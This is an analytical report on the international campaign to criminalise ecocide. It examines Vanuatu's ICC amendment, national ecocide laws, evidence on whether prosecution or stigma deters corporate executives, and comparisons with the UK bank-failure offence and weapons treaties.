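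The draft elements answer some of the Panel's critics. Heller had argued that a mine director who sincerely valued copper above a river might escape conviction. Under Vanuatu's commentary, a defendant "recklessly disregards" excessive damage if he knows that the harm is likely to be severe and the benefits limited but goes ahead anyway, or if he fails to consider them. That seems to answer most of Heller's objection, because the director's private opinion of copper would no longer matter much. The commentary also says that the crime excludes lawful, useful activities if the operator minimises the damage and no less harmful alternative exists. This is close to what Robinson wanted for his hypothetical company that supplies something essential. But the exclusion appears only in notes for delegations, which a court might not follow.

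The working group met only twice in 2024, and Vanuatu's proposal was one of several before it. Belgium, Mexico and Sierra Leone presented amendments of their own, while Trinidad and Tobago, South Africa and Kenya chose not to present older ones that were still pending. Trinidad and Tobago has wanted the court to try drug traffickers since 2009. Like the ecocide amendment, its proposal is a small island state's request for a new crime. It has stayed on the list without ever being voted down, and the ecocide amendment may be most likely to fail in the same way.

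In 2025 the crime of aggression took up the working group's time. Coalition for the ICC's *Bridging the Jurisdictional Gap* records at least one meeting a month on it from January until early July. When The Brussels Times asked Jojo Mehta, the campaign's chief executive, whether the campaign had lost momentum, she mentioned this (*Campaign for recognition of ecocide enters new phase at international court*). She did not mention that Vanuatu was one of five states that had asked for the monthly meetings. Vanuatu wanted the court to have the same jurisdiction over aggression as over the other crimes it can try. Ecocide had to wait partly because Vanuatu, its sponsor, had other priorities.

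The outcome of those talks gives some idea of how long ecocide might take. Germany and the other states that wanted to amend the aggression rules were only trying to widen the court's powers over a crime it could already try. Even so, the Assembly of States Parties decided in July 2025 to take stock in 2027 and return to the proposal at a special session in 2029. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) notes that 49 of the court's 125 members have ratified the original 2010 amendments on aggression, and that the court has never opened an investigation into the crime.

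Ratification can be slow even when an amendment is uncontroversial. At the 2019 session where Vanuatu first raised ecocide, the Assembly made it a war crime to starve civilians deliberately in a civil war. By November 2024, 18 states had ratified that amendment. At that pace, an ecocide amendment would bind fewer than twenty countries five years after its adoption.

The Assembly's 2026 session opened in The Hague on 30 November and runs until 7 December. As of 5 December, the Assembly has not adopted the ecocide amendment. Weiss and colleagues mention that some experts have suggested it could be adopted in 2030. That looks optimistic, because the Assembly will not settle the aggression question before 2029 and ecocide is more controversial.

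### A court under attack

The American pressure that has led some members to leave the ICC also gives the remaining members less time and political capital for adding a new crime. *Governing Under Siege* (Jimenez Martinez, 2026) reports that this year's session lasts 8 days instead of the planned 11 and that the court's president is under US sanctions. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) urges members to prioritize protecting the court and those who cooperate with it.

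The United States has also asked for an amendment, one that would stop the court from prosecuting nationals of countries that reject its jurisdiction (Asem, 2025, *ICC shuns US demands to drop Israel war crimes probe*). The Assembly refused. An ecocide amendment, by contrast, could expose American executives to trial. A government that wants to avoid provoking Washington further therefore has an easy reason to say that the amendment should wait.

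Weiss and colleagues largely accept that the timing is bad. They say that the ICC is currently "not well-equipped to adopt ecocide as a fifth crime". It is short of money and would need environmental scientists and forensic ecologists. Its prosecutors have not charged anyone with an environmental crime in more than twenty years, although the destruction of Ukraine's Kakhovka dam in 2023 gave them an opportunity to consider it. Weiss and colleagues' doubts deserve more weight than the same doubts from an opponent, because they are sympathetic to the campaign. They invited Mehta, Sands and Whiting to speak at their symposium, and they still want the bar association to support the amendment.

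Weiss and colleagues support the amendment mainly because national courts could then prosecute ecocide. Under universal jurisdiction, a country's courts may try certain grave crimes regardless of where they happened, as German courts have done with genocide. Each country decides which foreign crimes its courts can hear, so an amendment would not bring ecocide under this principle automatically, as Weiss and colleagues think, but recognition at the ICC would certainly make it easier to argue for including it. They also consider a separate ecocide court. It could employ the right scientists and might escape some of the pressure on the ICC, but states would have to negotiate and fund it from scratch, and it would start without the ICC's 125 members.

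### Laws, bills and statements

The campaign has had more success with national governments, but its news tends to mix laws with speeches, so the table separates them. Most of the dates since late 2025 come from Stop Ecocide International, which has an obvious interest in a high count. Weiss and colleagues are the source for many of the earlier bills.

| Status | Where | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
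| National law | France | August 2021 | A climate law created a lesser offence called ecocide |
| | Mauritius | April 2026 | New crime, with fines and up to 10 years in prison |
| | Belgium | 1 September 2026 | Ecocide article in the new penal code took effect |
| Regional law | European Union | April 2024 | Directive mentions ecocide only in its preamble |
| | Council of Europe | December 2025 | Convention on environmental crime opened for signature; it does not use the word |
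| Bills and draft laws | Azerbaijan, Brazil, Dominican Republic, Italy, Netherlands, Peru, Scotland, French Polynesia | By late 2025 | Proposals at various stages |
| | DRC | December 2025 | Bill lodged in parliament |
| | Argentina | June 2026 | Two Senate committees approved a bill |
| | Mexico | September 2026 | Bill introduced in Congress |
| | Croatia | September 2026 | Government approved a bill and sent it to parliament |
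| Party policy | Finland (Social Democrats) | May 2026 | Adopted at the party congress |
| | Germany (Greens and Left) | July 2026 | Called for a separate crime of ecocide |
| | Denmark (Radikale Venstre) | September 2026 | Adopted as party policy |
| ICC proposal | Vanuatu, Fiji, Samoa | September 2024 | Amendment submitted |
| Statements of support | DRC, Nigeria, Republic of Congo, Burundi | October 2024 to July 2025 | Backed an international crime |
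| | Iran | October 2026 | Called for an international crime; not an ICC member |

The campaign's figure of "30+ countries" is accurate only if every row in the table counts equally. The table contains 24 sovereign states, with Scotland counted as the United Kingdom and French Polynesia as France. Another ten or so countries, which bring the total above 30, had ecocide in their criminal codes long before the campaign existed. Vietnam adopted such a law in 1990, and Russia, Ukraine and several other former Soviet republics did so between 1996 and 2003. Only three countries in the table have passed a national ecocide law since the campaign began.

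The campaign also cites 72% public support, from a 2024 Ipsos survey for Earth4All and the Global Commons Alliance, two environmental initiatives. That is the share of respondents across 18 of the G20 countries who agreed that it should be a criminal offence for government or business leaders to approve or permit actions that cause serious damage to nature and climate. Earth4All's chair is also on Stop Ecocide International's list of people. More importantly, it is easy to agree that leaders should not be allowed to cause serious damage. The statement did not mention the ICC or the jobs and tax revenue that might be lost, which are the issues governments argue about.

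A vote in October 2025 gives better evidence of what governments think. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include states as well as environmental groups, adopted a motion calling for recognition of ecocide and asking ICC members to "evaluate" an amendment. Vanuatu co-sponsored it. Stop Ecocide International's *Governments vote for recognition of ecocide at world's largest conservation congress* reports that 77% of the votes cast by states and government agencies were in favour. But Mehta told The Brussels Times that 46 states took part, with more voting in favour than abstaining and a handful objecting, so the 77% probably leaves out many abstentions.

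She named Oman, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Norway among the objectors. Only Norway belongs to the ICC, so the amendment would face fewer oil states there than in a vote of all countries. Norway's objection is still a bad sign, because Norway is a rich democracy that usually supports both environmental treaties and the court. Its opposition makes it less embarrassing for other oil producers to object.

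### How much of this is the campaign's doing?

The ICC proposal is the campaign's clearest achievement. Its text is identical to the Panel's, the supporting documents credit the Panel by name, and the campaign had worked with Vanuatu for years. Without Stop Ecocide, Vanuatu might still have raised environmental crime at the court, but it is unlikely to have submitted this text in 2024.

Belgium's parliament voted to make ecocide a crime in February 2024, but left out much of the Panel's definition. The crime as adopted requires damage that is severe, widespread and long-term, which is stricter than the Panel's test. The act must also already be illegal, so the crime does not cover the permitted but "wanton" destruction that the Panel tried to include. Within Belgium, it applies mainly to matters under federal control, such as the North Sea, because the regions handle most environmental law.

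The European Union gave the campaign even less. The Commission left ecocide out of its draft directive on environmental crime, but the European Parliament wanted it in. They compromised on a recital, an explanatory paragraph with no legal force of its own. According to the recital, the most serious offences "can encompass conduct comparable to 'ecocide'", some member states already have such laws, and international bodies are discussing the idea. The Council of Europe's convention covers intentional acts that do irreversible, extensive and substantial damage. This leaves out most corporate pollution, because companies rarely intend it.

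Mehta cites these European texts as support for the talks at the ICC, while the EU recital cites international discussions as a reason to mention ecocide. Norms should spread roughly this way if states imitate one another, but it also means that a single success can be counted several times.

Some of the progress that Mehta describes has causes other than the campaign. She told The Brussels Times that the movement had accelerated, and gave as one example Ukraine's use of its own ecocide provisions against damage from the Russian invasion. Ukraine adopted those provisions in 2001, before Higgins had proposed anything. In April 2026 a report backed by the Lebanese government used the word "ecocide" for the destruction that military activity had caused in southern Lebanon. Both countries are using the word much as Galston did about Vietnam, to condemn what an army did in a war, and neither needed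 a campaign about corporate executives to do so. BISA's *The Politics of Ecocide after the Rome Statute* (2026), a conference panel announcement from the British International Studies Association, likewise traces states' interest to settings including small island diplomacy, the Ukraine war and EU criminal law.

The campaign has people working in Mauritius, Croatia, Argentina, Mexico, Finland and Denmark, which have all recently taken steps towards ecocide laws, but it also has a group in Norway, which has not. An organisation with volunteers in more than 45 countries will have someone in almost any country that passes a new environmental law, so their presence is weak evidence that they caused it. The campaign probably deserves most of the credit for putting the word "ecocide" on the agenda and less for what the resulting laws contain.

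### The rival proposal

Governments that want to punish environmental destruction could also use a convention on crimes against humanity that UN members are preparing to negotiate. It would oblige the countries that join to prevent those crimes and prosecute them in their own courts. In January 2026, IUCN (2026) asked the preparatory committee to include "widespread, long-lasting, or severe destruction of the natural environment" when it is a means of harming civilians. *Criminalising Catastrophe* (Rohini Mehta, 2026) describes a similar proposal from the American Branch of the International Law Association.

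This idea is also older than the campaign. Just Security, a law and policy journal, traces it to 1986, when an expert working for the International Law Commission proposed treating serious breaches of environmental obligations as crimes against humanity. Most of the Commission agreed, but its drafting committee moved environmental damage into a separate article, which the Commission dropped ten years later.

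A new convention would not need 84 votes at the ICC, and national courts could apply it even if American sanctions halted the ICC's work. The threshold for damage is also lower than the Panel's, because the destruction need only be widespread, long-lasting or severe. But a crime against humanity has to be part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. A company that poisons a river to save money on waste disposal is not attacking anyone in the usual sense, and destroying an uninhabited reef would not count. Rohini Mehta calls the proposals "normatively laudable" but thinks building them on the Rome Statute's framework creates serious practical obstacles.

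The two proposals are compatible in principle, and IUCN supports both. But they compete politically, because a government can support the weaker one and say it has dealt with the problem. The DRC's endorsement already shows some confusion between them. Eco Jurisprudence Monitor quotes the country's environment minister asking for a crime "recognised under Article 7 of the Rome Statute". Article 7 covers crimes against humanity, whereas Vanuatu is proposing a separate Article 8 ter.

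A recent policy paper from the ICC prosecutor's office creates a similar difficulty, because reluctant governments may treat it as a good reason to wait. In it, the office promised to make environmental damage a strategic priority when investigating the four existing crimes. Jojo Mehta welcomed the policy but correctly pointed out that it cannot cover reckless damage in peacetime.

### Still in the first stage

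IUCN's *Recognising ecocide as a crime*, an article on its congress website, claims that "a global norm is taking shape". That describes emergence, the first stage of Finnemore and Sikkink's norm life cycle, and the number of supporting governments is consistent with it. Weiss and colleagues name seven governments as sponsors or open supporters of the international crime, and all but Burundi can vote on the amendment. Jojo Mehta says that the IUCN vote added 18 more governments. Even if all 18 belonged to the ICC and voted yes, the total would be 24, well short of both the 84 votes needed and the 65 states at which a norm might be expected to tip.

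Another sign that a norm has reached its tipping point is that countries adopt it without pressure at home, as happened with women's suffrage. Support for making ecocide a crime still seems to depend on the campaigners. Few governments have taken up the idea where the campaign has no people, apart from those that already had such a law or were using the term to describe damage from a war.

Of the states that support the norm, the DRC comes closest to being a critical state. Its forest is important to the climate, and foreign companies run many of its largest mines. If parliament passed the bill lodged in December 2025 and prosecutors used it against one of those companies, other governments would learn far more about what ecocide law means in practice than they have from Vanuatu's speeches.

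## Does the threat of prosecution deter company leaders?

Few countries have an ecocide law so far. The campaign expects such laws to frighten people who have a great deal to lose, but not to produce many trials. In Project Syndicate in 2021, Kate Mackintosh and other members of the Panel argued that ecocide charges could deter better than charges of genocide or war crimes do, because ecocide is largely a corporate offence. They reasoned that a company's value depends on its reputation and on investors' confidence, so its managers would dread standing "in the same dock as a war criminal". Even the risk of appearing to have committed an international crime might change their decisions.

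Jojo Mehta made a similar case in *Criminalizing Ecocide*, a December 2025 interview with the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs. She said companies treat regulation as a technical problem, emitting right up to the legal limit and reclassifying banned activities. Criminal law, she argued, makes executives ask whether they could be personally liable, and an accusation alone can bring down the share price. Mackintosh told the University of California that "ideally ecocide law need never be used".

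This argument is reasonable, because an executive has a salary, a public reputation and a comfortable life to protect, and can usually choose a less harmful way of doing business. But decades of research on how people respond to threats is less encouraging than the campaign's account.

### The parts of a threat

Deterrence means avoiding an act for fear of being caught and punished. Its strength depends on how likely, severe and swift the punishment is, and on whether the person knows about the rule. In the standard economic model, which Gary Becker set out in 1968, a would-be offender weighs the gain from the crime against the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. In the simplest version, doubling the sentence deters as much as doubling the chance of conviction.

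Real offenders seem to respond more to the likelihood and speed of punishment than to its severity. The political scientists Jo and Simmons (2016) describe a growing consensus among criminologists on this point in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*. A belief in severity encouraged longer sentences in the United States in the 1980s, but later research gave more support to measures that raise the risk of arrest, such as extra policing. In a large study of developing countries, higher conviction rates tended to go with less crime, even after the researchers controlled for the death penalty.

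The campaign has an advantage in awareness, because a large company has lawyers to tell its directors about a new crime, whereas Jo and Simmons suspect that many rebel groups had barely heard of the ICC in its early days. The proposed law would also carry severe penalties. But it is weak on the likelihood and speed of punishment, which seem to matter most. Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician and military commander, was arrested in 2008, and the ICC did not reach a final decision in his case until 2018.

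### A worked example

The mine director in the earlier example, whose engineers warn him that a waste dam is likely to fail, might earn a $1 million bonus for approving it anyway. He faces 20 years in prison, the maximum under Belgium's ecocide law, and would pay $5 million to avoid each year. The dollar amounts are invented. Avoiding the whole sentence would be worth $100 million to him, and the strength of the deterrent depends on how likely he thinks he is to receive that sentence.

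| Chance of conviction | Expected time in prison | Expected cost to him |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 7 days | $100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | About 73 days | $1 million |
| 1 in 10 | 2 years | $10 million |

At odds of one in a thousand, the threat offsets a tenth of his bonus, so he approves the dam. He starts to hesitate only at about one in a hundred. Raising the maximum sentence to 40 years would double every figure in the last column, but a director of 55 might hardly notice the difference.

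The sum leaves out several things that help the campaign. An investigation is more likely than a conviction and could end his career by itself. If he sees a one in fifty chance of an investigation that would cost him $20 million in future earnings, that adds $400,000, four times the expected cost of prison at the lowest odds. He would also have to serve any prison sentence himself, whereas his employer could pay a fine for him. And he doesn't have to give up the mine, because he could build a safer dam. If the safer dam would reduce his bonus by only $200,000, even a small risk of prosecution is enough to make him choose it. An ecocide law should therefore be better at improving the design of projects than at stopping them, because people need less fear of prosecution to choose a safe option when it is cheaper.

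Other factors left out so far weaken the threat. The dam may not fail until after he retires, and he may sincerely expect it to hold. He may never do any calculation. He may also find it cheaper to avoid knowing about the danger than to remove it, for example by asking the engineers not to put their warning in writing. Most importantly, he has to guess the odds of prosecution, and if he knows of no executive who has ever stood trial, he may well treat them as zero.

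### What studies of companies have found

In *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), Simpson, Rorie and colleagues gathered 265 studies of how laws, punishments and regulators affect corporate crime. They calculated 25 average effects, grouping the results by type of measure and by whether the study looked at individuals, companies or whole regions. Sixteen of the effects pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant and none was strong. They called the findings "inconclusive".

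All four significant results came from regulatory policy, such as inspections, or from combinations of measures. The campaign's claim is mainly about laws and punishments, and neither had a significant average effect by itself. Simpson and colleagues had too little data to estimate the effect of laws on individuals. They found 17 estimates of how punishments affect individuals. In the larger group, which had 11 estimates, the average correlation was 0.029, which would account for less than 0.1% of the variation in offending. Some of the research measured only what people said they would do.

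These findings don't prove that punishment fails, because most of the averages come from fewer than ten studies and official records include only the offences that somebody discovered. But the more careful studies tended to find less deterrence. Experiments found less than other designs, and studies with statistical controls found less than those without, as one would expect if some of the apparent deterrence had other causes.

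Nearly half of the estimates concerned environmental offences, for which the results were somewhat better. When Simpson and colleagues separated the offences by type, both laws and punishments appeared to reduce environmental crime by companies. They thought it premature to draw conclusions from these comparisons, which rest on very few studies.

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a later analysis by much of the same team, reached a similar result using 80 estimates from 58 studies. Among measures used alone, only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies, and not in every kind of study. *Protocol for Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson, 2020) is a plan for another update.

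Some of the most encouraging environmental evidence is about ordinary fines. A 2026 comment in ICC Forum cites a review by the economists Wayne Gray and Jay Shimshack, which reports that in the year after a polluting plant was fined, water pollution violations across the same American state fell by two thirds. Nearly all of the fall came from general deterrence, meaning that other plants took the fine as a sign that the regulator had become tougher. The effect did not extend to plants across the state border, which had a different regulator.

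These plants faced a modest penalty from a regulator they dealt with regularly, whereas an ICC trial would bring a severe penalty from a court that most executives have never had to think about. The fines are therefore some evidence that the likelihood of punishment matters more than its severity, but they are weak evidence about prison. Simpson and colleagues also give no separate estimate for prison terms. The campaign may be right that jail frightens executives in a way that fines do not, but that belief is based more on reasoning than on data.

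### What studies of the ICC have found

Research on the ICC is more favourable to the campaign, but it is about soldiers and politicians. Jo and Simmons studied 101 countries with a recent history of civil war, using data from 1989 to 2011, which includes 13 years before the court existed. After allowing for whether a war was going on, the type of government and other differences, they estimated that the forces of governments that had joined the court deliberately killed about 47% fewer civilians than those of governments that had not. Each step towards stronger domestic law on international crimes went with a further fall of about 39%.

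However, governments choose whether to join, and one that plans to kill civilians has a good reason to stay out. Jo and Simmons tried to correct for this by comparing similar countries and controlling for signs that a government already favoured peace or trials. The result held, though they concede that these methods cannot account for every hidden difference.

They also found that killings by governments fell by about 43% for each additional investigation or similar step the prosecutor took per year. This fits the view that visible enforcement matters, but it is weaker evidence of cause. The measure counts the court's activity worldwide, so other changes during the same years could explain part of the fall.

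Jo and Simmons distinguish fear of the court itself from what they call social deterrence, the fear of how donors, voters and allies will react. Joining the court was associated with a larger fall in killings where governments received more foreign aid and where human rights organisations were growing. The campaign could use this finding, since executives depend on investors and customers somewhat as poor governments depend on donors, but nobody has tested whether the analogy holds for executives.

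The results for rebels are weaker. Jo and Simmons (2017) published a correction after another researcher found duplicate records in their data on 264 rebel groups. The court's investigations and warrants still seemed to restrain rebels, but only marginally, and a country's joining the court may have been associated with more rebel violence. The error did not affect the results for governments.

The findings of single-country studies vary even more. *International Punishment, Expression, and Atrocity Prevention* (Dancy, 2024) reviews many of these studies. In Libya, armed groups and officials behaved better immediately after the court issued statements and warrants. In Kenya, joining the court changed little, but killings by state forces declined once the court began investigating. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, atrocities increased around the time one rebel leader was convicted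 and declined around the time another surrendered.

The threat sometimes seems to backfire. In a London School of Economics analysis of Darfur (LSE, 2021), civilian deaths rose more than fivefold with the first arrest warrant, then fell in later stages of the case. In *Without an army*, a study of International Criminal Court indictments, attacks by the accused leaders' groups dropped sharply at first but returned to their earlier level when the court kept up the pressure. One reason, Kim (2026) suggests, is that rebels with no safe way out of a war may attack civilians to improve their bargaining position. *Effective Threat, Ineffective Action* (Alleyne and Morales-Arilla, 2026), a study of state killings in Venezuela, calls the court's influence there "narrow".

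An executive can resign, so the threat of prosecution is less likely to trap him. But these cases give little support to the campaign's hope that the threat alone will be enough. In Kenya the change came with an investigation, and Dancy thinks that international courts generally prevent violence by expressing norms, and that fear plays a part only in some situations.

### How likely is a conviction?

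Jelena Aparac, a former member of the Promise Institute's working group on ecocide, doubted that executives had much reason to fear prosecution. In Völkerrechtsblog's *A Missed Opportunity for Accountability?* (2021), she pointed out that the ICC had been able to try corporate directors since 2002 but had not prosecuted one, despite growing evidence that companies contribute to international crimes. She was therefore surprised that the Stop Ecocide Foundation expected companies to start changing as soon as a state proposed the new crime. The 2026 comment in ICC Forum still relies on cases against Congolese commanders to predict how the court would treat executives, which suggests that there was no corporate case to use.

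Those cases would not help a prosecutor much. The mine director is a fairly easy defendant, because he approved the dam himself after a warning. The chief executive of the parent company, in another country, would be much harder to convict:

- **Acting through others.** In the case of Germain Katanga, a militia leader, the judges required an organisation whose members carry out orders almost automatically. Companies mostly work by delegation.
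- **Assisting the crime.** The prosecutor must show that the accused acted for the purpose of facilitating it, and few executives want a river poisoned.
- **Failing to control subordinates.** The appeal judges overturned Bemba's conviction partly because the trial judges had paid too little attention to the limits on a commander whose troops were abroad. An executive with a distant mine could make the same argument.

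The ICC Forum comment also warns that companies could hire experts to play down the harm, or divide information so that no single executive has all of it. An ecocide law might then affect companies' record-keeping more than their conduct on projects such as dams.

National courts, which Mehta expects to handle most cases, may be more likely to convict executives because they could use their own rules on who is responsible. French authorities have opened a criminal investigation after a carcinogenic chemical was found in a resident's garden at more than 800 times the legal limit. Some have called it the EU's first ecocide case. The threat to an executive may therefore depend less on the International Criminal Court than on whether the country where he operates has active prosecutors.

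Aparac proposes letting the ICC try companies as well as people. Prosecutors who can charge only individuals have to explain why they chose a director far from the scene, and they may lack the money for specialists in business and the environment. An explicit provision on companies would help them justify the choice and the expense, and would make it harder for a company to let a junior employee take the blame. Simpson and colleagues offer some support, since they found that punishing companies seemed to reduce financial crime while punishing individuals did not. But the states that negotiated the Rome Statute considered corporate liability and rejected it, partly because many national legal systems did not have it. Adding it now would probably make the law a better deterrent but even harder to pass.

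### Killean's three barriers

Rachel Killean supports a revised version of the crime of ecocide, but she is cautious about its effects in *What Role Can the Crime of Ecocide Play in the Corporate Context?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025). The barriers she describes include the slow path to adoption and the mixed evidence on deterrence, including for crimes by powerful people. The campaign's main argument is that executives have a lot of money and reputation to lose, but she notes critics' reply that both also help executives fight an accusation or explain it away.

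Her remaining barrier is structural, because much environmental destruction is slow and results from the ordinary working of an economy that depends on extraction, whereas criminal law focuses on individuals who did something exceptional. A law could still usefully deter exceptional recklessness, but there is a limit to what frightening individuals can achieve. If one director refuses to approve a dangerous dam, a company that still expects to profit from it can look for another who is less afraid of prosecution.

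Killean asks campaigners for "legal humility", a phrase she takes from the criminologist Kieran McEvoy. She wants them to admit the uncertainty and present criminal law as one tool among many, alongside regulators, civil lawsuits and rules that make companies check for harm in advance. The review of corporate research by Simpson and colleagues supports this approach. It found that only combining several measures had a small but consistent effect on both individuals and companies. A threat of prison would probably work best combined with regular inspections, which would also produce the evidence prosecutors need.

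The threat of prosecution would also deter some executives more than others. The argument about share prices applies only to companies with outside investors, which account for 31% of the historical emissions tracked by the Carbon Majors database, cited in the ICC Forum comment. The head of a state-owned oil company has no share price to protect and may have a government willing to shield him. The law is most likely to influence an executive of a listed company who has a safer option at modest cost and works in a country that prosecutes polluters. Existing law probably already restrains him more than most executives.

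## Can a criminal ban change companies when nobody is prosecuted?

An ecocide law that prosecutors never used might still change how companies behave, because banks, insurers and employees can react to a new crime without waiting for a trial. This would be a stigma effect, in which people avoid an act because the law has publicly marked it as wrong.

Promise Institute Europe's *Back to Business* (2025) reproduces Kate Mackintosh's talk to a UN forum on business and human rights, in which she relied heavily on this effect. She expected a mere allegation to affect a company's access to markets and how its employees and customers treat it, in addition to the familiar damage to its reputation and share price.

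### How stigma would reach a company

The mine director with the doubtful waste dam depends on outsiders such as lenders and insurers. His company probably borrows to build the mine. A bank that has promised its own investors to avoid involvement in international crimes would have to ask whether the dam might amount to one. It could refuse the loan without a firm legal answer, because one mine is a small part of its business and it can lend to someone else. An insurer that covers directors against lawsuits could ask about the dam before renewing the policy, or refuse to cover claims connected with ecocide.

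The company's lawyers would probably advise caution too, since lawyers get more blame for missing a risk than for exaggerating one. Their memo would also be evidence that the director knew about the danger. An engineer who already thinks the dam unsafe might refuse to sign the drawings, or leave. A national regulator could also copy the Panel's threshold into its mining permits, so that inspectors could enforce it through routine checks and fines.

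Some of this is indirect fear of punishment, and lawyers and insurers would worry less after ten years without a trial. The engineer's conscience and the bank's promise might last longer, but they depend on people having heard of the crime and taking it seriously. Jojo Mehta told GJIA, the Georgetown journal, that legislative progress on ecocide is "way ahead of public knowledge", and called this a nice place to be. That may well help when lobbying diplomats, but it weakens the stigma, because it is hard to shame a company over a crime its customers haven't heard of.

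Mackintosh also argued that criminal law spares victims from paying for a civil case and enduring years of proceedings while the harm continues. Victims get this benefit only if prosecutors act.

### Did companies change when states proposed the crime?

In 2021, Völkerrechtsblog quoted the Stop Ecocide Foundation's prediction that as soon as a state submitted a proposal, "we will start to see changes in the way corporations behave". This can be tested, because Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa submitted a proposal in September 2024 and companies have had more than two years to react.

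*Ecocide Law for the Paris Agreement* (2023) explains why supporters expected such an early effect. Fossil fuel projects take decades to pay off, so even the risk that a future law will make them illegal weakens the case for starting them now. The reasoning is sound, but the size of the effect depends on how large the company thinks the risk is.

Suppose a hypothetical oil field costs $1 billion to develop and then earns $100 million a year for 30 years. If the company discounts future money at 8% a year, the earnings are worth about $1,126 million today, or $126 million more than the field costs. The last 20 years of earnings account for about $455 million of that value. If the company sees a 10% chance that an ecocide law will close the field after ten years, it loses about $45 million in expected value and still goes ahead. It would cancel only if it put the chance above roughly 28%.

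Few oil companies can have thought the risk was nearly that high, because states had yet to adopt or ratify the amendment. Even if they did, a prosecutor would have to persuade judges that it covered this field. The proposal therefore probably affected only projects that were barely worth doing anyway.

The people with the best reasons to publicise a success have not given an example of one. When GJIA asked Mehta in 2025 which approaches had worked best with the private sector, she described growing interest from sustainable businesses and supportive statements from investors. That November, Mackintosh told an audience of business specialists how stigma should work but named no company that had changed a project because of it. If a large mining company had done so, either of them would probably have mentioned it.

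The investor statements come from the International Corporate Governance Network, whose members manage $70 trillion, according to *Business within planetary boundaries*, a piece promoting the law on the website of the CBI, Britain's main employers' group. The network asked governments to support an ecocide crime at the UN climate conferences of 2021 and 2022. Both statements came before the proposal, so they can't be a reaction to it. The $70 trillion is also the total its members manage, and asking governments to pass a law doesn't commit any of those members to sell shares.

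Declarations by companies have the same limitation. Stop Ecocide International's *Ecocide law* invites businesses and financial institutions to call on governments to support the crime. Companies that sign may be sincere, but Mehta herself says those already operating sustainably stand to gain, because the law would hurt competitors that cut corners.

Examples of a changed decision would be a bank turning down a loan, an insurer adding an exclusion, or a company redesigning a dam, and giving the proposal as a reason. A proper test would compare lending policies, insurance contracts and annual reports from before and after September 2024. It would also have to account for the European Union's directive on environmental crime, which member states had to put into national law by May 2026. A European company that has become more careful since 2024 is more likely to be reacting to that directive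 than to the proposal, because national prosecutors can enforce the directive.

So there is little evidence for the prediction so far. It could still be partly right, because companies rarely announce why they dropped a project. But the campaign also makes a large reaction less likely by reassuring businesses. The CBI piece says most companies have "nothing to fear", and Mackintosh said the crime would apply only to a very small number of extreme cases. This is probably true and helps win support, but investors who believe it have little reason to sell.

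### The British crime of causing a bank to fail

Britain has a crime aimed at reckless executives, but it appears never to have prosecuted anyone for it. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission recommended stronger punishments for senior bankers whose reckless misconduct brought down a bank. Parliament created the offence in 2013, and it took effect on 7 March 2016.

The official notes to the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013* (2013) limit the crime to senior managers of banks, building societies and the largest investment firms. A 2021 review by HM Treasury, the finance ministry, sets out what a prosecutor has to prove:

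- The manager took or agreed to a decision, or failed to prevent one.
- The manager knew that the decision might cause the institution to fail.
- The manager's conduct fell far below what one could reasonably expect of someone in that position.
- The decision led to the failure of the institution, or of another in the same group.

The maximum sentence is seven years in prison. As with ecocide, the defendant must have known of a risk. The British test of unreasonable conduct is closer to Heller's preferred test than to the Panel's. The big difference from ecocide is that the bank must actually fail, rather than just be put in danger.

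Black and Kershaw, in *Criminalising Bank managers*, note that the parliamentary commission knew the crime would be hard to prosecute but argued that it would make managers "pause for thought". Black and Kershaw hoped so too, but warned that prosecutions might never happen or might fail. When the law took effect, the barrister Gerard Forlin told New Law Journal that he would be very surprised if a court ever convicted anyone under it, though it might discourage recklessness.

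HM Treasury's review covers enforcement in some detail and mentions no prosecution. One reason is that there was almost nothing to prosecute, as the review also records that no bank or building society had entered insolvency since the end of 2014. The Bank of England rescued the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 by selling it to HSBC for £1, but that crisis began with the American parent.

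Banks stopped failing after the offence threatened bankers with prison, but nobody can tell from this record what the offence contributed. Banks rarely fail outside a financial crisis, and Parliament changed a great deal else at the same time. The 2013 law also made large banks separate their high-street business from their trading, and gave the Bank of England a new way to make investors absorb a failing bank's losses.

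The wider accountability rules have left more evidence. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began on the same day as the offence, regulators must approve each senior manager, and each manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. Firms must also check every year that these people are still fit for their jobs. Managers therefore find it harder to claim that a failure was someone else's responsibility.

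The regulators' own reviews are favourable. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime* describes its 2019 review, which found that managers had become clear about what they were accountable for, and that the rules had often led them to take more responsibility for problems. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the banks' financial safety, evaluated the rules in 2020. Regulation Tomorrow's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) summarises the PRA's conclusion that senior people were taking greater responsibility for their actions, and that firms and the PRA found it easier to hold them to account.

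About 95% of the firms that the PRA surveyed said the SMCR had a positive effect on individual behaviour. But Reid points out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the survey covered only 120 of the 1,500 institutions concerned. The larger problem is that the PRA supervises these firms, and few compliance departments would want to tell their regulator that its rules weren't working.

If these rules changed behaviour, they did so with very little punishment. By HM Treasury's count, the regulators had brought only one case by 2021 over conduct after the rules began. That case appears to be the one against Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, whom they fined £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. But managers face more than stigma. They deal with the regulators constantly and need their approval to hold the job, so a regulator can end a career without going to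 court.

Support for the rules has also weakened as the financial crisis has receded. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2025) proposed to lighten the burden on firms while promising to keep the rules' overall effect.

### Weapons bans without the main powers

Supporters of new international crimes often point to weapons treaties, because several seem to have affected countries that never signed. Campaigners won bans on antipersonnel landmines in 1997, cluster munitions in 2008 and nuclear weapons in 2017. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of all three, much as they have stayed out of the ICC.

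The landmine membership in the table comes from *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), a notice by the mine-clearing charity MAG. The list of remaining mine producers comes from Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaigners' annual survey. The cluster munition figures come from Mines Action Canada's *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination* (2026). The numbers of countries that stopped are approximate.

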